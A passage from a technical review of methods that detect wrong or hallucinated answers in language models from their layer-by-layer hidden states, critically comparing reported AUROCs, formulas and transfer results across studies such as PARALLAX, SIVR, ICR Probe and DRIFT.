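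On CoQA with Qwen-7B, the AUROC was 0.511 for stability and 0.474 for convergence, both close to chance. The sum of the two scores had an AUROC of 0.767. Across all 24 combinations, adding the two scores improved on the better one by an average of 0.13, while combining dispersion and drift added at most 0.024. Bu and colleagues describe stability and convergence as effective individually and complementary, but that does not explain how two scores near chance could produce a sum that performs so much better.

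In principle, the sum of stability and convergence can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly even if each score alone does no better than chance. Suppose two right answers have stability and convergence values of (0, 10) and (10, 0), and two wrong ones have (4, 5) and (5, 4). Each score alone has an AUROC of 0.5, but the sums are 10 for the right answers and 9 for the wrong ones. This requires the two scores to have large errors in opposite directions that almost cancel.

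The position of the inflection layer could cause such errors. If the method places it a few layers later on the same rising curve, the stability score covers a wider range of similarities and falls. The convergence score often rises, because it covers only the steepest part of the curve. But this would cause such errors only if the two changes were about the same size in most answers, and Bu and colleagues do not report how the scores relate to each other.

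With uniform averaging instead of attention weights, the full method did worse than the best existing method in seven of the eight rows. On Natural Questions with Llama-8B, switching to the attention weights raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.84, so much of the advantage there came from the weights.

Bu and colleagues use the attention weights without rescaling them. If the attention head also covers the prompt, the weights on the answer's tokens add up to less than 1, and the total depends on the answer's length. With evenly spread attention and a 50-token prompt, the total would be about 0.06 for a three-token answer and 0.17 for a ten-token one. Token scores vary much less than these totals, so the answer's score would mostly reflect its length relative to the prompt. But in that case stability alone, which makes up most of each token score, should have ranked the answers almost exactly as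 the full method did, and it did not. An AUROC for the attention weights alone and a scatter plot of the two scores would probably show whether length dominates the answer's score.

### The correlation with semantic entropy

One of the existing methods in the comparison was semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning. In its simplest form, the score is the entropy of the groups' shares:

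$$\text{Semantic entropy}=-\sum_{c}p(c)\ln p(c)$$

Here *p(c)* is the share of answers in group *c*. Ten answers that all name Canberra give 0, nine for Canberra and one for Sydney give 0.33, and an even split between the two cities gives 0.69.

The correlation between semantic entropy and the hidden-state score ranged from 0.014 to 0.135 across all 24 combinations. Bu and colleagues conclude that the two methods detect different kinds of uncertainty and could complement each other.

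The correlation between the hidden-state score and semantic entropy is weaker than expected for two scores that both predict correctness. On CoQA with Qwen-7B, their AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.73. If the scores were related only through correctness, half the answers were right and both scores had bell-shaped distributions, the correlation would be about −0.19. It would be negative because a high hidden-state score is meant to indicate confidence, while high semantic entropy indicates doubt. The reported correlation was +0.083, which is less than half the expected size even if Bu and colleagues reversed one score before comparing them. Outliers could be responsible, since this type of correlation is sensitive to them. A more direct test would be to combine the two scores and check whether the AUROC rises.

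### When right and wrong answers stop changing

The idea that correct answers settle early can also be tested with answer probabilities instead of cosines or inflection layers. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) used the tuned lens to read the probability of every answer letter at each layer. They tested five models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. For each question they recorded the prediction depth, the layer at which the model's final choice becomes the most probable answer and stays so through the last layer. If B was the most probable letter up to layer 17 and C from layer 18 onwards, the prediction depth would be 18.

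Right and wrong answers followed very similar paths through the layers. The probability of the chosen letter jumped at about the same layers in both cases, though it levelled off at a lower value for wrong answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that simple methods based on these paths are unlikely to detect uncertainty well.

Wrong answers still tended to settle slightly later, as Bu and colleagues would expect. Kim and colleagues say that 97% of the correlations between being wrong and prediction depth were positive and that 80% were below 0.3, but their table shows 81 of 85 (95%) positive and 58 (68%) below 0.3.

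A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67 if half the answers are wrong and the depths have bell-shaped distributions, which is about as good as many hidden-state scores. The highest correlation, 0.484 for Mistral-7B on SciQ's science questions, would correspond to about 0.78. Prediction depth may therefore be more useful than the similar paths suggest, but its usefulness varied widely. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, Mistral-7B's wrong answers settled earlier than its right ones.

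The gap between right and wrong answers was wider on datasets where a model was more accurate. This trend was statistically significant for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, just short of significance for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and absent in the two larger models. These results all concern single-letter answers, so they may not apply to free text.

### Middle and late layers in vision-language models

Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, tested a simpler version of the early-settling idea on models that describe images. They split each description into short claims, such as "Each player is holding a baseball bat", and scored each claim separately. For each token, they averaged the hidden states of the last four layers, averaged those of the eight layers before them, and calculated the cosine between the two averages:

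$$\text{Stability}_{\text{mid–late}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos\big(\bar h_j^{\text{mid}},\bar h_j^{\text{late}}\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the claim. A high score means the representation had settled before the last four layers, which Atabuzzaman and colleagues treat as a sign that the claim is true.

The tests covered five models on photographs of everyday scenes, and two of them also on detailed captions and scanned invoices. In these nine settings, the AUROC ranged from 0.488 to 0.576. With LLaVA-1.5 on everyday scenes, true claims had an average score of 0.8689 and false ones 0.8674. The difference was statistically significant because there were many claims, but far too small to identify individual false ones. With Llama-3.2-Vision, false claims scored slightly higher than true ones.

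Asking the model directly whether the claim was true worked much better than the stability score. Atabuzzaman and colleagues gave the model the image and the claim, then calculated the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". This probability had an AUROC of 0.677 to 0.819 and beat the stability score in all nine settings. The average probability of the claim's tokens beat it in seven.

The choice of layers affected the direction of the result. An earlier version compared the second quarter of the layers with the last quarter. It had a higher AUROC than the newer version in three of the six settings where the researchers tried both, such as 0.628 versus 0.530 for Phi-3.5-Vision on invoices. But its AUROC was 0.471 for LLaVA-1.5 on detailed captions, below the chance level of 0.5. Atabuzzaman and colleagues chose the newer version because it was more consistent across the six settings.

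According to their algorithm, the hidden states come from the prompt that asks the model to check the claim, so they reflect how the model reads a claim rather than how it first wrote it. The experiment is therefore an imperfect test of the method Bu and colleagues propose. But it shows that similarity between middle and late layers can contain very little information about truth, even when the same run of the model provides a much better signal.

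### Newer models reach their final form later

The depth at which hidden states settle also depends on the model. Engineers study this because a model could save time by stopping at a middle layer once its prediction is ready, a technique called early exit. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared each layer with the last in eight models, using 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks. It measured the cosine similarity between hidden states, the cosine similarity between raw output scores from the logit lens, and the overlap between the ten most likely tokens.

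In Llama2-7B, similarity to the last layer rose early and smoothly. In newer models such as Llama-3-8B and the Qwen models, it stayed fairly low through most layers and climbed sharply near the end. Pythia-12B shifted in the same way during training, as its middle layers became less similar to the last one. Instruction tuning also delayed the rise in a small Qwen3 model.

Wei and colleagues found in an early-exit experiment that predictions settled late. They let each model stop at the first layer whose raw scores were similar enough to the final ones, which they could check because they had already run the whole model. They set the similarity threshold to skip as many layers as possible without losing more than about five percentage points of accuracy. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, Llama2-7B could skip 4.7% of its layers, Llama3-8B only 0.2%, and Qwen2-7B none.

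The trend is not uniform. Wei and colleagues scored each model's suitability for early exit by combining similarity with the share of layers skipped. The score fell from 0.52 for Llama2-7B to 0.46 for Llama3-8B, but it was 0.51 for the newer Qwen3-8B and 0.59 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the highest of the 19 models. Some of the late rise may also come from the limits of the logit lens.

The most important result for a reliability score is that the similarity of hidden states to the last layer varied little between inputs. Wei and colleagues describe the pattern as largely a property of the model. Any differences between right and wrong answers would therefore be small, as in the image descriptions, and a threshold for settling "early" in one model could be meaningless in another.

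The three measures can also give different answers about when a token has settled. In GPT-OSS-20B, the raw scores were similar to the final ones throughout, while the ten most likely tokens kept changing. In Qwen2-7B, the raw scores had little or negative similarity to the final ones through most layers, although the most likely tokens began to overlap with the final ones sooner. Any claim about early settling therefore needs to be tied to a specific measure.

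### Late settling in long reasoning

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, start from the opposite assumption. They argue that a prediction that changes in deep layers shows that the model is putting more effort into the token, so late settling should be a good sign. They use the logit lens to obtain a provisional prediction at every layer and compare it with the final one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

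$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=H\Big(\frac{p+q}{2}\Big)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

Here *H* is entropy. The divergence, measured in bits, ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no tokens in common. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. A token that settles only in roughly the last 15% of layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model) counts as a "deep-thinking token". The deep-thinking ratio is the share of an answer's tokens that are deep-thinking tokens.

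This is a loose definition of settling. If the final prediction gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, a layer that gives them 30% and 70% has a divergence of 0.30 and counts as settled, even though its leading token is different. The definition also does not require the prediction to stay settled. A token that comes close to its final form at layer 10, moves away and returns at layer 35 has a settling depth of 10. Kim and colleagues would record the later layer if the leading answer changed in between.

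Chen, Peng and colleagues tested the ratio on three sets of competition mathematics problems and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. They used eight versions of reasoning models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families and sampled 25 answers per question. They sorted the answers into five equal groups by ratio, calculated each group's accuracy, and measured the correlation between ratio and accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.687 and was negative in only 2 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark.

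These correlations may overstate how accurate the ratio is for individual answers. If accuracy rose from 60% to 62% in equal steps across five evenly spaced groups, the correlation would be 1, but the AUROC would be barely above 0.5. With only five points, two unrelated quantities would also have a correlation at least as strong as 0.687, in either direction, about one time in five by chance. The consistent direction across 30 combinations is better evidence than the size of the average correlation.

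The result was also much weaker for similarity between hidden states. When Chen, Peng and colleagues replaced the divergence with cosine similarity to the last layer's hidden state, the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.869 to 0.633 on AIME 2025 and from 0.895 to 0.172 on HMMT 2025. When they instead used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between predictions, the correlation on AIME 2025 was −0.698.

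They also used the ratio to choose between answers. They sampled 48 answers to each problem, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this gave 94.7% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and used about half the compute. The size of this gain is uncertain because another of their tables gives 90.0% for the vote among all 48, a larger difference between baselines than the improvement. The main results also don't include a vote among 24 randomly chosen answers, which would have used about the same compute.

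The method calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each answer, which worked as well as using the whole answer. This is odd if the ratio measures effort on the difficult steps, because most of the reasoning comes later.

### Effort, length and the mix of tokens

Answer length might instead explain why the ratio correlates with accuracy. In an example from Chen, Peng and colleagues, a correct answer had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, while a wrong answer to the same problem had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. Shorter answers were generally more accurate, and the average correlation between brevity and accuracy was 0.594, not far below the ratio's 0.687.

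In one answer, Chen, Peng and colleagues observed that common words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while numbers after an operator or equals sign settled late. The number 13 also settled earlier after its first appearance. A long answer that keeps restating its results would therefore have a lower ratio of late-settling tokens than a short, direct calculation, even if the model processed each new step the same way.

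The relationship with accuracy reversed when Chen, Peng and colleagues changed the reasoning level of GPT-OSS-120B. At a higher level, where the model writes more before answering, its accuracy rose but its ratio fell on both benchmarks they examined. They suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens and revises each one less. They warn that ratios from different models or settings may not be comparable.

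Both views of settling could be right, but for different kinds of material. In a short factual answer, a name that changes late may mean that the model had no strong association for it. In a calculation, the model often cannot predict the next number until it has done the arithmetic, so late settling may be normal for a correct step. It is harder to argue that confidence links early settling to correctness, because correct answers in the reasoning experiments tended to have both higher confidence and more late-settling tokens.

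Comparing the same kind of token in every answer would reduce the effects of length and wording. On mathematics problems, researchers could measure the settling depth of only the final number in each answer, where it first appears, and report the AUROC for individual answers. If right and wrong numbers settled at the same depth, the mix of tokens would be the more likely explanation for the deep-thinking ratio.

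## Detectors trained on differences between layers

Chain-of-Embedding (CoE) and similar training-free scores reduce the movement between layers to a few lengths and angles. Suppose one answer's hidden state moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and another's moves from (1, 0) to (1, −1). Both move a distance of 1 and turn through 45°, so any score based only on distance and angle is the same for both. A classifier trained on labelled examples of the updates themselves, here (0, 1) and (0, −1), could separate them.

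The same problem affects real models. In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) plotted CoE's distances and angles for right and wrong answers in two models. The two groups overlapped heavily, and the pattern differed between the models. Logistic regression fitted to the same features had a consistently higher AUROC than the CoE formulas. Part of this gain probably comes from learning the sign of each feature's weight, which CoE fixes in advance.

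*PARALLAX* makes a similar comparison on Llama-3.3-70B. An existing method, HalluShift, uses the cosine distance between two upper layers as a sign of hallucination. It had an AUROC of 0.43 on TruthfulQA and 0.31 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several subjects. A classifier trained on differences between four upper layers reached 0.73 and 0.91. HalluShift's 0.31 on HaluBench is a moderate signal in the wrong direction, although *PARALLAX* describes it as near chance. Reversing the score would give 0.69, which is still below the classifier's 0.91, so the classifier's advantage isn't only due to correcting the sign. Some of it may come from using two more layers.

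### How each layer updates the hidden state

In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether attention or the feed-forward network contributed more to each update. Comparing the sizes of the two contributions was not enough, because the feed-forward network processes the output of attention and may only reinforce it.

Instead, they compare the direction of the update with the attention weights. For token *i* at one layer, they calculate how strongly the update $\Delta h_i$ points along the hidden state of each token *j* in the context:

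$$p_{i,j}=\frac{\Delta h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert}$$

Softmax turns these values into shares that add up to 1. The ICR score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these shares and token *i*'s attention weights, averaged over all heads. It covers only the 20 tokens that receive the most attention.

For example, two context tokens with values of 2 and 1 would have shares of 73% and 27%. Attention weights of 70% and 30% would then give a divergence of 0.001 bits, while weights of 10% and 90% would give 0.32. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention dominated the update, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward network did. They did not test this by switching off either component.

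The formula may also be sensitive to unusually long vectors. Zhang and colleagues call $p_{i,j}$ a projection length, but their formula divides by the length of $h_i$, and a projection length would divide by the length of $h_j$. The published formula gives larger values to tokens with long vectors, so an attention sink could dominate the shares.

The ICR Probe averages the scores over the answer's tokens to get one number per layer, then passes these numbers to a small neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters. Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 examples from each of four datasets and used 80% of them for training. They say the labels come from annotated hallucination datasets, but three of the four are ordinary question sets, and the paper does not give the rule for grading answers.

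The table compares the AUROC of the ICR Probe with that of SAPLMA, a 2023 classifier that reads hidden states from selected layers. Each cell lists the ICR Probe's result first.

| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.77 |

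The ICR Probe did better in 10 of the 12 cells and led by an average of 0.025. Much of its performance came from the score itself. With Qwen2.5-7B on HaluEval, the untrained score from layer 11 had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the trained probe. But layer 11 was the best layer for this dataset, and a user without labels would not have known to choose it.

Most of the signal also remained without the attention weights. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with equal weights in Gemma-2, AUROC fell from 0.80–0.84 to 0.77–0.80. The score then measured only how evenly the update pointed along the context tokens. Removing the middle third of the layers reduced the probe's performance most on three of the four datasets.

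### How widely one token spreads across layers

Srey and colleagues make a weaker assumption than CoE does: that uncertainty affects how widely a token's hidden states vary across layers. Their method, Sequential Internal Variance Representation (SIVR), trains a model to determine whether wide variation is a good or bad sign for reliability.

They calculate three numbers for each token *t*. The first is the generalised variance, a measure of the volume that the token's hidden states occupy across all layers:

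$$v_t=\log\det(\Sigma_t+\alpha I)$$

Here $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance matrix of the token's hidden states and *α* is a small constant, as in EigenScore. The second number, circular variance, ignores length. It rescales each layer's hidden state to length 1, averages the results, and subtracts the length of the average from 1:

$$c_t=1-\left\lVert\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\frac{h_t^{(\ell)}}{\lVert h_t^{(\ell)}\rVert}\right\rVert=1-\sqrt{\frac{1+LS_t}{L+1}}$$

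$S_t$ is the average cosine over all pairs of layers, so circular variance is another way to measure between-layer similarity. The third number is the entropy of the model's output probabilities at that token.

In the first example grid, the hidden states of "capital" are (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3). They point in nearly the same direction, so their circular variance is only 0.003. They also lie on a straight line, so the determinant of their covariance is zero before *α* is added. The hidden states of "Sydney" are (3, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 5), which give a circular variance of 0.20 and a positive determinant.

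SIVR's two variances measure the overall spread of a token's hidden states, regardless of the order of the layers. Swapping layers 1 and 2 would change the path that CoE measures but leave both variances the same.

For each token, SIVR combines the three numbers with a ten-number summary of the token's hidden states. It passes the whole sequence to a small transformer, which predicts whether the answer is wrong. Keeping the tokens in order helps preserve local signals that averaging would hide. For example, in a false statement that Praia is a city in Portugal, the generalised variance rose sharply at "Portugal".

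Srey and colleagues tested SIVR on 12 datasets that covered fact-checking, trivia, medicine, mathematics and reasoning. They labelled answers by exact match or by wording overlap with the reference, and trained on 80% of each dataset. The table gives the average AUROC across the datasets. TAD, another trained detector, uses attention weights and token probabilities.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
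|---|---|---|---|
| CoE-C | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Output entropy | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| TAD | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| SIVR | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

SIVR had the highest average for all three models, but its results varied widely between datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.89 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on MMLU. With Llama-3.2-3B, it was only 0.51 on MMLU.

With Ministral-8B, the two variances that measure spread across layers had an average AUROC of 0.71 on their own, compared with 0.75 for the full hidden states. Adding output entropy to the variances raised the figure to 0.76, and adding the summary of the hidden states raised it to 0.78. Training the same model on entropy alone would show how much the variances contribute.

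Srey and colleagues also describe two common mistakes that SIVR makes. It can miss an error in one decisive word when the rest of the answer is fluent, and it can flag a correct answer that contains rare names or technical terms.

### Differences compared with the layers themselves

The classifier in *PARALLAX* allows a more direct test of whether the differences between layers carry the signal. The paper calls it DRIFT, but this report uses the name "difference probe" to avoid confusion with Bhatnagar and colleagues' unrelated earlier detector of the same name and with the drift score in D2HScore.

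The difference probe uses hidden states from 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the way through the model, averaged over the answer's tokens. Four layers make six pairs. For each pair of layers *a* and *b*, the probe receives the difference between their averages, the cosine between them and the distance between them:

$$\phi_{ab}=\big[\,\bar h^{(b)}-\bar h^{(a)},\ \cos(\bar h^{(a)},\bar h^{(b)}),\ \lVert\bar h^{(b)}-\bar h^{(a)}\rVert\,\big]$$

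The method produces 49,164 numbers in Llama-3.3-70B, which logistic regression converts into a probability of hallucination. The comparison version joins the hidden states from the different layers into one list without subtracting them.

If both versions use the same layers, the joined list contains everything in the difference vectors. A probe can recover any weighted difference from it by giving opposite weights to the two layers:

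$$w\cdot(\bar h^{(b)}-\bar h^{(a)})=w\cdot\bar h^{(b)}-w\cdot\bar h^{(a)}$$

The joined list cannot be recovered from the differences, because adding the same vector to every layer would change the list but not the differences. Taking differences therefore removes any signal that all the layers share. The difference probe's only other inputs are the six cosines and six distances.

*PARALLAX* tested both versions on 12 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows the average AUROC of each version and of SAPLMA, which *PARALLAX* implements as a probe on the last token at a single layer.

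| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| Difference probe | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Joined layers | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| SAPLMA | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The joined layers did better than the difference probe on TruthfulQA for every model. On HaluBench, they did better for eight models, worse for three and the same for one, but most of the gaps were tiny. Both results may partly reflect the wording of the answers, because *PARALLAX* found that a score based only on their text had an AUROC of 0.69 on TruthfulQA and 0.77 on HaluBench. One part of the paper describes the joined version as using only three layers, but other parts describe it as using the same layers as the difference probe. If it used three, it achieved these results with less information than the difference probe had.

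A probe on a single layer did almost as well as the difference probe, which used four. With Llama-3.3-70B, a probe on the layer at 80% depth reached 0.718 on TruthfulQA and 0.895 on HaluBench, compared with 0.729 and 0.915 for the difference probe.

Differences between layers were enough to reach 0.88 on HaluBench, but the hidden states worked at least as well without subtraction. There is therefore little reason to think that the change between layers holds evidence that the states themselves lack. The advantages of the ICR Probe and SIVR over SAPLMA may come from their other inputs, since the ICR Probe also uses attention weights and SIVR also uses output entropy and the full sequence of tokens.

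### Scoring a question before the model answers it

The earlier DRIFT detector takes its input from a single intermediate layer, so it does not compare layers. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, nevertheless describe it as detecting "representational instability". They argue that this layer contains signs of uncertainty that the model discards near the output because they aren't needed to predict the next token.

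Before the model writes anything, the detector can pass the hidden states of the question's tokens to a small transformer, which estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. A second version also includes the answer's tokens. To create labels, Bhatnagar and colleagues had each model answer every question once and asked GPT-4o whether the answer matched the reference.

The experiments tested three models on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions (questions about named people, places and things) and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B.

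| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT, question only | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| DRIFT, question and answer | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Across all three models, the question-only version beat semantic entropy in 11 of 12 settings, even though semantic entropy requires several sampled answers. Bhatnagar and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each setting, which probably inflates the figures somewhat.

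A score based only on the question estimates how likely the model is to know the answer, so it cannot distinguish a good answer to that question from a bad one. EigenScore has the same limitation. Bhatnagar and colleagues also say that their method cannot detect reasoning mistakes or errors that the model learned from false training data.

### Choosing a layer automatically

The best layer for DRIFT on WebQuestions was around layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and layer 28 of 35 in Gemma-3-4B. Using the middle layer would therefore suit only LLaMA-2-7B. Training a detector at every layer would find the best layer but would take more computation.

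*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* tested four explanations for why intermediate layers work well. Each explanation led to one or more rules for choosing a layer.

| Explanation | Rule |
|---|---|
| The layer contains rich, varied meaning | Choose the highest effective rank across examples |
| Its features suit the task | Choose by a trial probe's error, or by the size or consistency of its training gradients |
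| It compresses unnecessary information | Choose the smallest average turn between one token and the next |
| It has a high capacity for information | Choose the highest intrinsic dimension |

None of these rules consistently found good layers, but the explanations may still be right, because a rule can fail if it measures the property badly. Intrinsic dimension, for instance, often had two peaks, one in the intermediate layers and a higher one near the output, so choosing the highest value tended to select a late layer. The researchers suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects the wording of the next token.

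Their solution is to choose the first peak that is not soon followed by a higher one. In an invented nine-layer model, suppose the intrinsic dimensions are 8, 12, 11, 13, 15, 14, 13, 12 and 18, and the rule checks the next three layers. It rejects the peak of 12 at layer 2 because the values then rise from 11 to 15. It accepts the peak of 15 at layer 5 because the next three values fall. Choosing the highest value, 18, would have selected layer 9 instead.

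The researchers report that this rule consistently selected the best layer or one close to it, on question answering and summarisation. The rule requires no labels, but training a detector on the chosen layer does. They also found that reading the hidden state at the end of the first sentence worked better than reading it at the end of the answer, where repetition and changes of topic can obscure the signal.

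### How well detectors transfer to new datasets

Trained detectors lose some of their advantage on questions from other datasets. The table gives their average AUROCs on the dataset that supplied their training examples and on different datasets. The last three rows come from Srey and colleagues, who compared the full SIVR with one version that used only the two variances and entropy, and another that used only hidden states.

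| Detector | Model | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICR Probe | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| ICR Probe | Llama-3-8B | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Variances and entropy | Ministral-8B | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Full SIVR | Ministral-8B | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Hidden states | Ministral-8B | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Compact features transferred better than full hidden states. Srey and colleagues suggest that hidden states contain more task-specific detail, so a classifier can more easily rely on patterns that do not hold elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller difference with Gemma-2, where the ICR Probe lost 8.6% on average and SAPLMA lost 10.2%. They say that all their results for the other models stayed above 0.6, but their table contains two lower values for Llama-3. The lowest was 0.57, for a probe trained on SQuAD and tested on TriviaQA.

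DRIFT transferred much better despite using full hidden states. With the layer fixed at 19 in Qwen2.5-7B, most AUROCs on new datasets were between 0.72 and 0.88 when it used only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also used the answer. It had far more training data, with about 31,000 labelled answers from TriviaQA alone, compared with about 800 for most of Srey and colleagues' datasets. Three of DRIFT's four datasets also consist of short factual questions, so the change between datasets was smaller than from trivia to mathematics.

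In *PARALLAX*, difference probes trained on medical questions, legal questions or RAGTruth did worse than guessing when tested on HaluBench, with AUROCs of 0.31 to 0.35. The size of the drop in AUROC from switching datasets is uncertain, because the paper gives two figures for a probe trained and tested on HaluBench, 0.80 in the transfer table and 0.91 in the main results.

All these tests changed the dataset but kept the same model. A detector that used full hidden states would be difficult to transfer between models, because the entries have no shared meaning across models and the length of the states often differs. SIVR's variances and entropy are defined the same way in every model, so a detector that used only those might transfer more easily.

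Adapting a detector to new questions may take only a few hundred labels. Srey and colleagues report satisfactory results with 128 training examples, and *PARALLAX* reports that its difference probe came close to its best performance on TruthfulQA with 250. Without labels for the new questions, however, a trained detector may do worse than a simple score. Output entropy, which needs no training, had an average AUROC of 0.64 on the seven datasets in the Ministral-8B transfer test, higher than any of the three transferred detectors.

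## Why studies disagree: answer length, labels and benchmark design

A trained detector can learn from its examples whether more movement between layers indicates a reliable or an unreliable answer. The designers of a training-free score have to assume one or the other. Ding and colleagues treat more movement as a sign of a reliable answer, while Bu and colleagues and Atabuzzaman and colleagues treat stability as the sign. The three groups also made different choices at almost every other step.

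| | Ding and colleagues | Bu and colleagues | Atabuzzaman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sign | More movement | A stable early phase, then a steady approach to the final state | Little change between middle and late layers |
| Measure | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Cosine |
| Layers compared | Adjacent ones | Each layer with the last | The last four with the eight before them |
| Tokens | Those that receive the most attention | All, weighted by attention | All tokens in a claim |
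| Main tasks | Mathematics, science, general knowledge, reading comprehension | Short answers to factual and reading questions | Descriptions of images |
| Labels | Exact match with the reference | Mostly word overlap with the reference | GPT models' judgments of each claim |

### Which differences could reverse the result

Switching from distance to cosine can by itself reverse the result. In Qwen2-7B, Wang and colleagues found that the hidden states of right answers moved farther between layers than those of wrong answers but changed direction less. A larger change therefore pointed to a right answer when measured by distance and to a wrong answer when measured by cosine. However, the choice of measure cannot explain all the disagreement. HalluShift treats a large cosine distance between layers as a sign of a wrong answer, but in *PARALLAX* it scored well below 0.5 on HaluBench, so right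 answers usually changed more. That agrees with Ding and colleagues, who used distance, and not with Atabuzzaman and colleagues, who used cosine.

The choice of layers could also reverse the result. Suppose the hidden state for answer A points at 0°, 40° and 0° in three successive layers, and the hidden state for answer B points at 0°, 10° and 20°. A turns through 80° and B through 20°, so A looks less stable when adjacent layers are compared. But A looks more stable when the first layer is compared with the third, because the cosine is 1 for A and 0.94 for B. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tried two ways of choosing layers, and in one of six settings the AUROC was above 0.5 with one and below 0.5 with the other.

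There is less evidence that the choice of tokens affects the direction. When Ding and colleagues changed which tokens they kept, drift worked better or worse as a signal, but they report no reversal.

The type of task cannot fully explain the conflict, because Ding and colleagues and Bu and colleagues both tested their scores on GSM8K with 8-billion-parameter Llama models, and both scores did clearly better than guessing. Part of the disagreement may be only in how the researchers describe their scores, because the convergence score that Bu and colleagues use favours tokens that settle late.

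The last difference, labelling, is harder to dismiss because both the labels and the similarity scores can depend on answer length. Ding and colleagues compared their method with seven others, none of which was based on length.

### How length changes dispersion and drift

Dispersion depends on length even when length has nothing to do with quality. Suppose an answer's *T* token vectors are independent draws from the same distribution, with mean *μ* and an expected squared distance of $\sigma^2$ from it. The centre *c* is the average of the answer's own tokens, so each token pulls the centre towards itself:

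$$h_t-c=\Big(1-\frac1T\Big)(h_t-\mu)-\frac1T\sum_{s\neq t}(h_s-\mu)$$

The terms are independent, so their expected squared lengths add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h_t-c\rVert^2=\Big(1-\frac1T\Big)^2\sigma^2+\frac{T-1}{T^2}\sigma^2=\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac1T\Big)$$

With $\sigma^2=1$, a two-token answer scores 0.50 and a fifty-token answer scores 0.98, even if the two are equally good. Ding and colleagues average the distances without squaring them, which brings the scores closer together, at roughly 0.71 and 0.99. Multiplying the squared distance by *T*/(*T* − 1) would remove the bias under these assumptions.

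The bias is large for answers of a few words and almost disappears for long ones. Answers of 200 and 1,000 tokens would score 0.995 and 0.999. But real tokens are not independent. If the average correlation between pairs of tokens is *ρ*, the expected value becomes $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(1-1/T)$. A long answer may cover more topics, so its tokens may be less correlated on average. If *ρ* were 0.6 in a ten-token answer and 0.3 in a hundred-token one, their scores would be 0.36 and 0.69. The simple correction would not remove this difference.

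Length tends to push drift the other way, because drift uses an average over tokens. Suppose that at one layer, each token's update has a part that all tokens share, with a squared length of 1, and an independent part with an expected squared length of 1. The average update over *T* tokens then has an expected squared length of

$$1+\frac1T$$

This value is 1.5 for two tokens and 1.02 for fifty. Ding and colleagues keep only the most attended tokens, but this does not prevent the effect. They keep a fixed share of the tokens, so a longer answer still contributes more of them.

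### Labels based on word overlap

Many studies label an answer by how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It then combines precision (that sequence as a share of the answer) and recall (that sequence as a share of the reference):

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

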